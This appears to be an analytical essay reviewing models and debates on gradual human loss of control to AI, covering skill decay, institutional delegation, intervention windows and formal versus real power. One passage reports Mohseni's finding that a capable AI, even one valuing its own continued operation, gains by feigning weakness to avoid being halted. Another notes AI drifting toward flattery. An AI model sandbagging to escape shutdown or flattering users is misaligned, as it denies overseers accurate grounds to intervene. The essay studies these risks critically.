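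The penalty that people can impose on self-directed AI is proportional to the share of people who are independent. With Lo and Zhao's numbers, that share must be at least 40% for compliant AI to outgrow self-directed AI. Suppose an AI generation lasts six months and one generation in 100 brings a failure. Selection then favours full independence, and people keep control. If AI becomes five times as reliable, selection favours an independent share of only 32%, which is below the threshold, so people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

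If AI never failed, independent people would take about 12 generations, or 300 years, to fall from 90% to 10% of the population through inheritance alone. But a profession can lose a skill within one career if its members stop practising. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reliability from a model of skill loss, and recommends regular practice without AI, like fire drills. In the model, skills collapse beyond a critical level of AI capability, and policy alone cannot restore them. According to the paper, current evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not this threshold.

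Sahoo describes a faster route, through institutions. Governments tend to deal with visible crises and neglect larger risks that build slowly, a tendency Sahoo calls policy myopia. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention. Institutions then delegate more to AI, and their staff lose the ability to challenge its recommendations. In the model, this ability shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions delegated, plus another 9% if nobody uses it. With full delegation and no practice, it halves in under four years.

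Sahoo's central estimate is that the point of no return comes 15 to 20 years after the process begins, with a range of 8 to 50 years across the parameters tested. The estimate rises to 25 to 35 years with formal channels for contesting AI decisions and with rules that reserve attention for important problems.

The decline is largely built into the equation, which lets human capacity stay the same or fall but never rise, however much a government spends on training. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23% of its original level even with full delegation and no practice. Sahoo replies in effect that institutions wouldn't pay for such training, because rebuilding expertise competes for money with crisis response and efficient AI.

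The evidence for that reply is thin. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo also says that prevention still made up about 52% of all federal spending in 2024, but $92 billion was less than 2% of it. Whatever the correct share, AI was not allocating the budget, and Congress could have voted to restore the money. The case shows that governments can neglect prevention for a long time, but not that they can lose the power to resume it.

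### A window that closes in 2027

In one simulation, posted on an online forum, the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The simulation models power concentrating in a few AI companies, not the loss of human influence altogether. The companies gain power as their systems improve and replace workers. Public awareness lags visible unemployment by 1.5 years, and policy lags awareness by another 2.5 years. Lobbying then weakens the laws that pass.

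The date depends heavily on these two delays, which total four years, and on how quickly jobs disappear. In the fastest scenario, the companies hold 60% of power, which the author treats as the crisis point, by 2031, so the date is 2027. In the two slower scenarios, the crisis comes in 2038 and 2041, so the dates are 2034 and 2037.

To support the claim of fast job losses, the author cites an estimate that existing technology could automate 57% of American working hours, and predictions that AI will do nearly all office work by 2027 or 2028. But firms don't automate every job they could, and most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment.

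The politics of 2026 also fit the model only partly. The June export order and the AI bills in Congress came without mass unemployment to set off public concern. But the slow progress of those bills suggests that a 2.5-year delay between awareness and law may be too short. The model's estimate of lobbying relies on figures such as OpenAI's sevenfold increase in spending from 2023 to 2024. A company that has just started lobbying can easily multiply its budget for a year, so such an increase is weak evidence of later growth.

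The author accepts that the dates could be wrong by three to five years, which is about as long as the gap between the last chance to intervene and the crisis. The model also leaves out energy shortages and treats the leading companies as one group despite the rivalry between the United States and China. It therefore gives little reason to treat 2027 as a deadline. It is more useful for showing that the last chance to act comes before the crisis by at least the time people need to notice the problem and pass a law.

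### Would people react in time?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson thinks that people can deal with most of these problems as they appear. Resistance to an AI takeover or a coup may be hopeless by the time it is obvious, so early work on those risks is urgent. A gradual loss of influence would give people years to study it and to use powerful AI against it. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would also all have a strong reason to act.

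On this view, the intervention rate rises as the damage becomes visible. Suppose people react to the loss of oversight itself, and each loss of ten percentage points brings a 20% chance that they intervene. Oversight then falls from 90% to zero without any intervention only 13% of the time. This probability is the same whether the fall takes ten years or a thousand, because people also react sooner when the losses come faster.

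The argument fails if the process moves faster than people can respond, or if they watch the wrong thing, such as formal approvals, which can continue even as people pay less attention. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which simulates AI systems that build their successors, suggests that people can lose control smoothly within months or a year or two, with no single handover to warn them.

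Jedlička expects people to react even before the damage is visible, and uses "social singularity" for the point where the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development. Fear of a point of no return could then keep people from reaching it. Workers have resisted new technology before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters fought for limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier machine-breakers did.

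Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. This could make it more likely that at least one of them intervenes. If each of the three regions had a 25% chance of never intervening, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three would fail to act would be less than 2%. But the regions buy from some of the same suppliers and compete with one another, so their chances aren't independent. A region that restored oversight alone might also lose ground to the others.

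Resistance can fail, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could contain an uprising. If they are right, anger would raise the intervention rate only while people still had some means of resisting. Jedlička gives no probabilities, says that the reaction could take years or decades, and accepts that people could lose control permanently. He makes a good case that the intervention rate won't simply fall as oversight declines, but gives no reason to expect it to stay high enough.

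### Relying on AI for warnings

Davidson's argument relies heavily on AI advice. If developers solve alignment, the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where their rivalry was heading. Cooperation would be easier because there would be only a few dozen leaders, and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

Good advice helps only if leaders take it, and one reply to Davidson points out that political leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones. Davidson also describes a scenario in which truthful AI disappears from the market because customers prefer flattery and candid answers embarrass developers. Countries then struggle to make agreements, because neither side will let the other inspect its AI closely enough to check that it would keep a promise. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than expected but still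 unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep candid models for their own use.

Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system gains by appearing weaker. This holds even for an aligned system that values continuing to operate, as long as it loses little by hiding its capability, is likely to succeed, and highly capable systems aren't too common. Tests would then fail to show people when to intervene. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone.

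Davidson would go beyond taking advice from AI and hand many decisions to AI known to be aligned, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent. By contrast, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) expresses concern about remedies that give a supposedly good AI more control. Handing over control may improve decisions for a long time, but if people have misjudged the AI, they will have less power to correct the mistake.

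### Power that exists on paper

People might give up nearly all day-to-day decisions and still keep their votes, offices and property. Davidson argues that human owners would receive the income from AI, and that governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. These legal rights could keep the intervention rate from falling to zero. If the rate never fell below 0.003 a year, an intervention would eventually be certain, but once oversight had gone, the average wait would be more than 300 years.

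Some people could keep much more power than others. Davidson thinks that once developers have solved alignment, extreme concentration of power among a small elite is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone. In a calculation by Mohseni, a twentieth of the population controls something AI depends on, such as computing. Even if the AI doesn't care about people, this group stays as well off as before until the AI can produce 92% of its output without human cooperation. The rest already need strongly aligned AI to stay as well off when that figure is 50%, because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and lose more in a conflict. Some people could still intervene in such a world, but they might not want to help the majority.

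People can also keep formal power after losing real control. One reply to Davidson gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and later monarchs gave up powers with such examples in mind. The history supports both points, since an office can remain after its power is gone, but its holder may fight before losing that power.

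*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a modern version, in which an organisation keeps human experts in a chain of AI decisions only so that someone can take the blame. The experts' signatures would be legally valid, but the experts would have no meaningful control over the result. A right to intervene is also of little use if the person who holds it can't find staff to carry out a different decision.

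People may also trade away their power. Another critic imagines a ruler who accepts a century of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI do as it pleases with the ruler's domain afterwards. Rivals who refuse such deals fall behind, which puts pressure on them to accept. Better advice wouldn't prevent this, because everyone in the example understands the bargain.

Relying on property makes people more dependent on courts and tax offices than they are now. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on dividends in an economy that no longer needs human work may be unable to recover from a single failure to enforce the law.
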